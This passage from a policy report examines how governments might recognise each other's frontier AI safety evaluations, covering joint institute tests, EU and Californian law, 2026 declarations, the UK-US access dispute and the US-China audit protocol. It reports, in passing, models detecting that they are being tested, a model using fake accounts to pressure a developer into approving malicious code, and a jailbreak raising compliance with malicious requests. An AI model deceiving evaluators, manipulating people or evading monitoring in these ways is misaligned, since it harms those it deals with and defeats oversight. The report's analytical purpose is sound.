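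The guidance sets no margin within which two institutes' scores count as equivalent, and it applies only to automated tests that already exist. *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the Australian government's summary, lists red-team tests, agents, human uplift studies, and tests of how a model tends to behave among the exclusions. Those are the evaluations a government would most want before letting the public use a model like Heron. AISI reports that the network will turn to agents next.

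Members have also not agreed on how flexible a template for evaluation reports should be, according to AISI's account of their talks in San Diego. Their choice will affect the common reporting format in the Paris Declaration of November 2026. A strict template makes reports easier to compare but may have no place for an unusual test, while a loose one lets an institute leave out the test setting that explains its score.

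For now, a host could reasonably call two institutes' results equivalent only if they are scores from the same automated test of the same named model version, the scores differ by no more than a margin chosen beforehand, and both institutes have shared their code and their results on each question. The host has no comparable basis for calling two uplift studies equivalent.

### Larger differences between institutes

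The joint tests avoided most of the conditions that would make two governments' evaluations of a new frontier model differ, most obviously differences in *elicitation*. A few weeks' work on a reading test produced a gap of more than 9 points, and skill and effort can affect scores far more on a test of dangerous abilities. One institute may hire virologists to coach Heron through a problem for a month, while another runs the questions once. A low score from the second institute is weak evidence that the risk is low. A high score is stronger evidence of danger, because poor elicitation cannot easily make a model look more capable than it is, unless the evaluators have tuned their prompts on the test questions or the model has found a way to cheat. A host might therefore accept weaker evidence that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

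*Depth of access* can lead to different results even when both institutes are equally skilled. With an open-weight model, every institute can examine the same files. But Heron's developer might give the home institute a version without filters and let it inspect the model's internals, while the host gets the version ordinary customers use. The host would then record refusals where the home institute recorded correct answers. Adan and colleagues argue that participants in joint tests should have direct access to the model, and some evaluations also require access to its internals. A recognition agreement could at least require each report to state the evaluator's access and whether the safeguards were on.

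*Undisclosed test sets* prevent outsiders from checking the questions, but institutes can share them with one another without publishing them. In the second exercise, Britain ran a 13,000-prompt cybersecurity benchmark that France had developed for internal use. Sharing biological tests is more sensitive. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, has set up an invitation-only working group to compare published methods of biological evaluation and their limitations. NTI (2026) describes the group's discussions as high-level and non-operational. The organisation hopes they will lead to voluntary reporting conventions that institutes in several jurisdictions can use. Such conventions would help a host understand a report on Heron, but the host would still need to see at least some of the questions to judge their quality.

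*Model updates* mean that two institutes may test different systems under the same name. Even without an update, Heron's answers can change if the company serving it compresses the model to save money or has a bug in its software, and an institute that runs its own copy can introduce a similar bug. These changes are hard to see in a total score. The home and host institutes could each ask Heron the same short set of harmless questions on the day they test it, and compare those answers before comparing test results.

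Shared code and identical settings will not help if a model recognises the test, because both institutes could then get the same misleading score. NAAIMES warns that a model may notice that it is being tested without mentioning it.

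## Equivalence clauses in AI laws and declarations

A regulator can rely on a foreign evaluation result only as far as its own law allows, even if two institutes agree on a model's score. As of early December 2026, no government had announced a binding agreement to recognise another government's evaluations of frontier models, but the European Union, California and the signatories of two international declarations had put some form of equivalence or recognition into writing.

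The closest thing to a general legal duty comes from trade law. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept the results of one another's product assessments "whenever possible", provided they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. These conditions leave a host plenty of room to refuse. The agreement also covers only goods, such as robots. A model like Heron, which people use over the internet, is probably a service and therefore outside the agreement.

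### Foreign inspectors under the EU AI Act

According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. Heron is a general-purpose model. If a company built software on it to identify people in video footage, that software would be an AI system.

Some high-risk systems need approval from a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check products against EU law. Article 39 of the Act allows an assessment body from outside the EU to do the same work if the EU has concluded an agreement with the body's home country. The body must also meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies, which include independence, technical competence and confidentiality, or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance".

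The equivalence in Article 39 of the EU AI Act applies only to the inspectors. A foreign body would check whether a system complies with the Act, whatever its own country's law required. The Act's preamble asks the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements for this purpose. The EU already has such agreements with the United States, Japan and other countries, but they cover only listed sectors, such as telecoms equipment, so the parties would have to add AI.

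Article 39 does not plainly cover general-purpose models because no notified body examines them. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to do their own evaluations, including adversarial tests, under the AI Office's supervision. The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. Any experts it appointed from abroad would be carrying out an EU evaluation, and they could not oblige the EU to accept one that their own government had already done.

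### The 2026 amendment

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through a regulation that also changed its aviation and machinery laws (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). One aim was to reduce overlap with *sectoral laws*, the EU's separate rules for products such as lifts and medical devices. Where a sectoral law already gives equivalent protection, the amendment allows it to replace overlapping requirements in the AI Act.

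This clause compares one EU law with another, so it does not give foreign evaluations any new status. It also concerns AI inside regulated products, so it excludes general-purpose models that companies offer as standalone products.

The amendment removed machinery from the AI Act's directly applicable high-risk rules, and the Commission has until August 2028 to put AI safeguards into the Machinery Regulation instead. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, give the example of a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a person. They accept that manufacturers can follow the AI Act's technical standards in the meantime, but object that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. A host could easily make the same mistake with AI evaluations by dropping protections too early, so it should keep running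 its own biology tests until the foreign tests that will replace them exist and work.

### Outside evaluators in the Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed, or if they searched for a qualified evaluator and found none. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk.

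Under the Code, outside evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and good information security, but they do not have to be based in the EU. Heron's developer could therefore propose the home safety institute as its outside evaluator and use one test for two regulators.

That would save work, but it would fall short of recognition, because the AI Office would treat the institute's report as evidence and still decide for itself whether the developer had met its obligations. Under the Code, another regulator's acceptance of a report does not make it sufficient. Confidentiality could also limit what the AI Office sees. Signatories agree to give it the available reports from outside evaluators, but only as far as existing confidentiality terms permit, and a government institute may have classified the part that the AI Office most needs.

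### California's version of "as long as"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains a clause much closer to the conditional formula. The law requires developers of frontier models to report *critical safety incidents* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. These include a loss of control that injures someone, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

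The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's duty to report incidents. It must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and its requirements for reporting incidents must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. Once a developer declares to the Office that it wants to use the substitute, it complies with California's reporting duty to the extent that it follows the federal rule. If it breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty.

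The arrangement ends if a developer withdraws its declaration or the Office revokes the designation. The Office must revoke it if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions. This is stricter than the European cases, where Germany's constitutional court decided for itself when to use its reserved power and the Commission kept Safe Harbour in force after the Snowden revelations.

The equivalence test depends mainly on what the federal document requires, so a strict rule might still qualify if a federal agency stopped enforcing it. The Court of Justice avoided this weakness in *Schrems* by requiring protection that works in practice. California might also be slow to notice a decline, because the federal rule need not require incident reports to go to the state. A host that copied the clause for AI evaluations should ask for regular evidence that the home institute is running its tests.

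The clause replaces only incident reporting. Developers must still publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a report covering their risk assessments and the involvement of outside evaluators. The Office can designate only federal rules, so it could not accept a British or European rule, however strict.

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. A Californian designation has no force in New York. A federal rule that allowed ten days would be stricter than California's ordinary deadline but looser than New York's, so California could reasonably call the rule equivalent while New York refused. Neither state's law provides for recognising another country's evaluation of a model.

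### The September call

The declarations of autumn 2026 are international but not binding. On 21 September, the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by leaders and ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 signatory countries by the next day. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed.

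The signatories want companies to accept mandatory pre-release tests and independent evaluation, and to give qualified evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

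The call's signatories demand that governments ensure countries in every region have access to "trusted evaluation". Most countries cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they would have to rely on somebody else's results. That would require something like recognition, which the call does not mention. The signatories also do not explain who would decide which evaluations to trust.

### What the Paris Declaration recognises

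Signatories of the Paris Declaration of 9 November 2026 commit themselves to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities", under the oversight of those authorities. A government that recognises a standard under this wording could still insist on running its own tests on Heron. The commitment also leaves national authorities to decide whether to recognise a standard at all.

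The same sentence calls for "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". A foreign safety institute might qualify, but the signatories did not agree who would judge its competence. Developers promised only to support independent evaluation where it is appropriate, proportionate to the risk and consistent with existing practices. A developer that had already given the home institute access could cite those qualifications if the host asked for access too.

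The promise to publish findings is more useful. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format and to create a public repository, which could hold red-team protocols, benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. If the home institute filed its report on Heron there, a host could see whether the filters were on and which languages the institute had tested. The host would still need a confidential channel to check the results, because the repository probably would not include the virology questions or the prompts that defeated the filters.

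The declaration's signatories also want rapid alert systems and timely information about serious incidents, and governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. An employee who knows that a company hid a failed test could then give the host evidence that outsiders rarely have. However, the signatories agreed only to explore whether a wider mechanism for cooperation would help.

### Who signed, and who did not

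The published lists of signatories differ because the declaration stayed open for new signatures. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. The list published on Government.nl the following day adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. The Dutch text also includes "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, a word missing from the Canadian text.

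*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement. The signatories did not agree on shared risk limits.

The September call is more demanding because it asks for mandatory tests, but the American and Chinese governments, whose companies build most frontier models, did not sign it. The Paris Declaration is weaker, but several leading developers signed it. OpenAI and Anthropic accepted commitments that their own government did not, so a host could ask them for evaluation findings but has no matching promise from CAISI. Canada is the only NAAIMES member on the published lists for both documents. To turn either text into a recognition agreement, most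 members would first have to accept commitments they have not signed.

Support for comparable evaluations extends to China. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), produced by a group led by researchers from Beijing and Cambridge, recommends coordinating safety evaluations so that they produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". Its contributors included Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent as well as European safety organisations, but it does not represent any government's position. Fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assessed had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. A host would need such arrangements to know when to stop relying on a foreign test.

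How much governments can agree on probably depends on which governments are negotiating. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups. It recommends that like-minded countries set safety thresholds together, because thresholds reflect values and risk tolerance. A group that includes both the United States and China would be better suited to standards that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. A global group could work on shared methods for studying how models work internally. Mutual recognition could follow the same pattern, with allies accepting some of one another's safety conclusions while adversaries begin with incident reports.

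### Certifying a whole country

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) proposed a much stronger arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, in which an International AI Organization would certify countries instead of companies or models. It would check whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards for civilian AI. National regulators would still deal with the developers, so a country with leading AI companies would not have to reveal those companies' secrets to international inspectors.

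Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop exporting specialised chips to uncertified countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making these bans a condition of certification. A country that failed to enforce them could lose its certificate, so each country would have a reason to act without waiting for the others. The model draws on the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering.

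The proposal could help countries with little capacity to monitor companies, because the organisation could do it for them. But a certificate for a whole country is open to Judge Ress's objection in *Bosphorus* that a general finding of equivalence covers too much. The organisation could fix this by issuing a separate certificate for each risk.

The penalty is harder to fix. Other countries could plausibly ban AI products from a small economy, but if the United States lost its certificate, they would have to block products from a large part of the world's software industry. The EU has twice replaced a data-transfer arrangement with the United States after its own court struck down the previous one, so governments would probably hesitate to impose a much more expensive ban. Smaller penalties, such as extra tests for one class of model, would be more credible.

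### A treaty that would need recognition

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" for models trained with more than an agreed amount of computing power. Safety institutes would evaluate these models during development, with access to their internal workings, and accredited private auditors would check the developers' security and management. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and would need both the United States and China to take part to be effective.

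The condition in the treaty's name applies to development, which may continue only while the risks remain acceptable. Scholefield and colleagues expect that institutes would have to recognise one another's results, because an institute may get deep access and the necessary security clearance only for models built in its own country. This is a stronger argument for recognition than saving money, because a host may be unable to run the same evaluation at any price.

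The proposal has a gap, since a host that cannot examine the model cannot use its reserved power. The proposed treaty provisions do not explain when a state could stop accepting another institute's results or what would happen next. They do allow inspections of computing facilities, perhaps by an international body, to reduce suspicion between states. Negotiators could extend those inspections to evaluations, so that outsiders could watch a test or repeat part of it without taking the model away.

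Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge a more basic difficulty, citing the British institute's own warning from 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe. One possible answer is to require a *safety case*, in which the developer must argue from several kinds of evidence that the risk is below a set level. Another is Luca Righetti's argument, which they discuss, that a model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Inferring safety from a failed test depends on good elicitation.

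Righetti therefore wants tests that would be hard to dismiss, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. A clear result from such a trial would be easier for a foreign government to interpret than Heron's 62% on a set of questions. But these trials can take months, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results arrive.

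## Britain, the United States and early access to models in 2026

In April 2024 the British and American governments agreed that their safety institutes would test advanced models together, share research and access to models, and exchange expert staff, according to the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Later that year the institutes tested Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before their release. Each institute ran its own tests rather than recognizing the other's, and they published the findings together.

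The British institute, AISI, later built a strong reputation of its own. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit weaknesses in computer security. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from this work (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations to see both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

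AISI had no legal right to any of this access. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access relies on the developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change that.

### The American measures of June 2026

In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the US government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The models returned on 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

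Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, says the Commerce Department was worried that users could get around the models' safeguards. A peer complained in the House of Lords that the president had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to act. Manthorpe, in *Andy Burnham’s AI Question*, describes a "major panic" among people outside the United States who work on AI policy.

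The export controls also made voluntary requests harder to refuse. A developer may decline to show the government a model, but it now knows that the government can, at very short notice, stop it from supplying foreign customers. The companies therefore had good reason to comply when the White House made a request about British testers that September, even if no law required it.

### September: who withheld what

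On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a version with relaxed safeguards for approved users in cybersecurity and the life sciences. In its announcement, the company said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access in the United States and abroad.

On 9 September several outlets followed up a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to AISI for testing before the launch, although similar American bodies had received it (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Jones reported that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute. However, AISI had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, just before its release in the first week of September. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*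 reproduces the Cabinet Office's on-the-record statement that this testing took place.

At this stage the decision appeared to be Anthropic's own, but Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that some people in Britain already feared Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. When an opposition leader raised the matter in the House of Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security but said it could also help keep people safer.

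On 24 September *Politico* reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *Politico*'s sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply (Stan, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, 2026). AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

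The anonymous American official gave two reasons. One was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models. The other was that the developers are American, and that the White House had handled every new frontier model this way. If that was the policy, it had not previously prevented early British access, since AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and Astra before their release.

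Two further claims are less certain. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) writes that an American order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1, but *Politico* reported only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to the request so far. The model launched more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the date of the request is not public. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) links the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies launched on 22 September. Neither company confirmed withholding those three models from AISI.

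### The October reversal

On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had changed its position on Britain's testing of AI models after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the *Straits Times*.

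Narayan confirmed the next day that Britain would keep its early access and said it had worked closely with the United States to do so. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that AISI could test the latest models. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

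Little is known about the terms. The *Telegraph*'s account covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although the September reports named only the first two. Developers can now share models with AISI without offending the White House, but nobody has announced a requirement to do so. It is also unclear whether American officials still get access first, how long AISI has access to each model, and whether it has received Mythos 5.1.

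On 17 November Cavanaugh and Camilleri said that access had been restored after 17 days. That is the time between the *Politico* and *Telegraph* reports, so the interruption may have been longer. By 11 October, 40 days had passed since Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without British testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that AISI can no longer take privileged access for granted.

### The case for going first

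The American argument for delaying British access is strongest for a model that is good at finding security flaws. Whoever gets the model first can find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers have anything similar. During the weeks this takes, every additional holder, even a friendly one, adds risk because a spy or a careless employee could expose the model. The United States was also asking its own companies to delay access that they had never been obliged to give Britain.

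But Britain wanted the same head start. Narayan said that two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots in systems the government wanted to protect. If Mythos 5.1 could find flaws in software that both countries use, British organisations had as much to repair as American ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, told the *Guardian* that the AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping a model from British testers for a few weeks protects it less than the American argument suggests.

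The British government also wanted to judge the risks for itself. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) compared AISI to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He argued that Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until the state employed people who could enforce them. The comparison overstates AISI's power, because a factory inspector could enter a mill without asking its owner's government.

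Both governments had interests beyond safety. The argument that the United States should go first "because they're American companies" applies to any model, however harmless, and going first gives Washington influence over who benefits from the technology. The British government hopes to build a testing and assurance industry, which it thinks could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. AISI's early access to models helps attract the experts this industry needs.

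A compromise on the order of testing is possible in principle, but it depends on how much time is available. Suppose a developer gives the US government a model 30 days before release and AISI has to wait for the American review to finish. A 20-day review would leave AISI ten days, and a 30-day review would leave it none unless the company delayed the release. The home authority also leads in aviation, but EASA was able to approve the 737 MAX in the same month as the FAA only because the two had worked in parallel. American officials could similarly have kept priority for the first week and then let AISI start while they continued.

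### If Britain had seen only American results

The reported dispute was about who got access to models and in what order. The American official did not criticise British testing, and the concern Narayan raised publicly was dependence on another country's technology. Neither government therefore had to decide whether the other's evaluations gave equivalent protection.

Suppose, though, that Washington had sent London a full report on Mythos 5.1 and British testers had never tested the model themselves. Britain could reasonably have accepted the raw scores, provided the logs came with them, because a model's ability to break into a common type of server doesn't depend on who runs the test. The two institutes had also tested models together, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that US evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's open-source testing software.

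Britain would have had much less reason to accept an American conclusion that the model was safe to release, because the stated purpose of the American review was to secure American systems. A favourable result would be weak evidence that a British hospital network with older software, or fewer people to repair it, would be safe. Britain might reasonably have wanted more time before release even if it agreed with every score.

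Britain would also have struggled to assess the US testing method. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reported in November that the administration was still withholding information about the framework. Officials may tell allies more in private, but a host that does not know which tests the home jurisdiction requires cannot judge whether they are equivalent to its own.

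AISI's work on Mythos 5 illustrates what a second tester can add. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that, during a British evaluation, the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and AISI both found it the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved or because the models had detected that they were being tested.

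If better training explains the models' good behaviour, the host has a little less reason to worry, but if the models recognised the test, that behaviour is poor evidence of what they will do in real use. A government that received only one evaluator's report might never learn that anyone disputed the explanation. This disagreement was between a government and a company, but two governments could easily have the same one.

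As a fallback, Britain's AISI could test models on general sale after their release, as an ordinary customer and with the safeguards on. It could not do this with Mythos 5.1, which only approved American organisations could use. A British law requiring testing before sale would not have helped, because Anthropic was not offering the model in Britain.

This exposes a weakness in the "as long as" formula, which lets a host defer because it can always resume its own review. Germany's constitutional court never needed the European Court of Justice's permission to read a European regulation, but here the home government could remove the host's power to review simply by asking two companies to wait.

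### What one institute can give another

The 2024 partnership provided for shared access to models, but an institute needs the developer's consent to share a company's model. The June export controls showed that it may need the home government's consent as well. Stan describes those controls as barring Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Read literally, that would include a British civil servant with a security clearance.

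An agreement between institutes also does not bind the more powerful offices above them. AISI's partner was CAISI, but the September request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, so AISI would still have been without the model even if relations between the two institutes had been excellent.

Test results are easier to share than models, but the most useful results can be the hardest to share. A full report on a cyber test might include working attacks on software flaws that nobody has fixed yet. The home government may want to fix the flaws first, or its intelligence agencies may want to use them. It could send an ally only the score, but the ally would then know that the model was dangerous and not which of its own systems to protect.

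For a host in Britain's position, a promise to "share findings" is therefore worth much less than an agreed date by which its own testers get the model. If the home government needs an exception for national security, the two sides could at least agree how long it lasts and who has to approve it.

### The agreement with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed their May 2024 partnership on AI. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three priorities for the two governments: working on compatible security standards, sharing more information, and holding regular exchanges on what frontier models can do and how to evaluate them.

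Under the first priority, the governments want interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This wording is unusually close to that of mutual recognition, but it refers to security practices and does not commit either country to accept the other's evaluation of a model. On testing, the governments promised only to explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

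The commitment on sensitive information is more concrete. Britain and Canada plan to send sensitive reports through suitable channels of the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Without these channels, two safety institutes would have to build their own secure system and clear each other's staff. But using an intelligence channel limits who can read the results, and would exclude outside researchers, who might notice a mistake.

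The United States has a hold over both Britain and Canada because the developers at the centre of the September dispute are American. Neither Britain nor Canada has a similar hold over the other, which makes it easier for them to agree but also limits what they can offer each other. Canada is strong in research but has less of a record in testing, since Adan and colleagues found no sign that its institute had run a model in any of the network's joint exercises.

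Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) had advised Britain in July to build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. The Canadian agreement could provide some of that leverage, particularly if France and Germany, which Kendall had named as possible partners in April, joined. An American developer would find a request for the same test harder to ignore if it came from several large markets rather than one. But for now, if the White House again asked developers to wait, the British and Canadian institutes could both lose early access to the same models, and neither could supply them to the other.

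## The United States and China: audit inspections and AI models

The September dispute was between two governments that trusted each other's testers. The United States and China trust each other much less, but in 2022 they settled a decade-old disagreement over audit inspections. The issue was whether American inspectors could read confidential files at accounting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges.

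### Why China kept the inspectors out

After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board inspects the auditors of companies listed in the United States, wherever those auditors work. Its inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, question the staff and read the *working papers*, in which auditors record the evidence for their opinion.

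China objected to a foreign agency using its powers on Chinese territory and feared that working papers might contain state secrets, especially those of state-owned companies. A 2009 Chinese rule required the papers to stay in the mainland, and the Securities Law in force since March 2020 bars foreign regulators from gathering evidence in China directly. An auditor therefore had to break either American law, by refusing the PCAOB, or Chinese law, by helping it. *US and Chinese regulators sign landmark agreement* (Sassi, Hung and Leung, 2022) traces the deadlock to 2012, when American regulators brought proceedings against the Chinese affiliates of the five largest accounting firms.

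The European Union allowed its member states to rely on Chinese regulators to inspect Chinese auditors, an option the United States never offered China. The European Commission made this possible in 2011 by declaring the audit oversight of ten countries, including China and the United States, equivalent to the EU's own.

### The threat of delisting

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million in sales. That December President Trump signed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act. According to the National Law Review, the act requires the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to identify companies affected by the inspection problem. The SEC had to ban trading in a company's shares if it listed the company three years in a row.

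The PCAOB formally found in December 2021 that it could not fully inspect audit firms in mainland China or Hong Kong, so the first trading bans were due in 2024. Congress later shortened the limit to two years. Mondaq's *PCAOB and China Sign Agreement on Audit Firm Inspections and Investigations* put the value of the at-risk securities at about $1.5 trillion.

Under the Act, Chinese companies could keep their auditors' files closed if they gave up American investors. The Act did not order China to do anything, so Beijing had to decide whether secrecy was worth losing those investors.

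### The protocol and the Hong Kong inspections

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. Miller Canfield's *U.S. and China Sign Statement of Protocol on China-Based Audit Firms Inspection* calls it the most detailed and prescriptive arrangement the PCAOB has made with any foreign jurisdiction. The PCAOB would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors could read complete working papers, keep the information they needed, and interview anyone who had worked on an audit.

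The Chinese authorities announced that documents would pass through Chinese regulators, who would also take part in the interviews. This allowed China to say that no foreign agency was acting alone on its territory, while the United States could still say that its inspectors saw everything. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said that the protocol gave her inspectors full access "on paper" and that the real test would come in practice.

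Two weeks before the signing, PetroChina, Sinopec and three other state-controlled companies announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited commercial reasons, but their departure also reduced the number of sensitive files that future inspectors might request. A home government could similarly exclude its most sensitive AI model from any inspection agreement by keeping it out of the host's market.

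More than 30 PCAOB staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong that autumn. They inspected eight audits, four by KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and four by PwC Hong Kong. On 15 December 2022 the board decided that it had received complete access and withdrew its 2021 finding, which stopped the countdown to delisting.

The results appeared in May 2023. All four KPMG Huazhen audits and three of the four PwC audits had serious deficiencies, meaning that the auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion. Across all the firms that the PCAOB inspected in 2022, about 40% of audits had such deficiencies. Eight audits are too few to estimate a national rate, particularly because inspectors look for risky ones. A deficient audit also does not prove that the company's accounts were false. But regulators who relied on these firms' opinions needed to know about weaknesses this serious. In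 November 2023 the PCAOB also fined PwC's mainland and Hong Kong firms a combined $7 million because staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

The arrangement has outlasted several rounds of tariffs and chip restrictions. The PCAOB had not issued another negative finding by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies still trade in New York in 2026. If China obstructs inspectors again, the board can issue a new finding, and two consecutive years of failed inspections would lead to a trading ban.

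This arrangement gave the PCAOB supervised access. It conducted its own inspections with Chinese officials present and accepted no Chinese inspections in their place. The PCAOB could easily use its reserved power because the threat of delisting remained in law.

An AI version of the protocol would need a similar source of pressure, which is hard to find. Beijing could ground Boeing's 737 MAX in 2019, but it has no OpenAI or Anthropic sales to threaten because neither company offers its models in mainland China. Washington could exclude Chinese AI companies from the US market, but Americans could still download the models those companies have already published.

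### American tests of Chinese models

Either government can test any model it can obtain, even without the developer's consent. In his 2025 AI Action Plan, President Trump told CAISI to publish evaluations of China's leading models, and CAISI has since done so regularly.

The first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. In November CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, and NIST described it as only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

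By May 2026 CAISI had a way to express the gap in months. CAISI (2026) judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. To reach that figure, it adapted *item response theory*, which examiners use to compare students who have sat different papers. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

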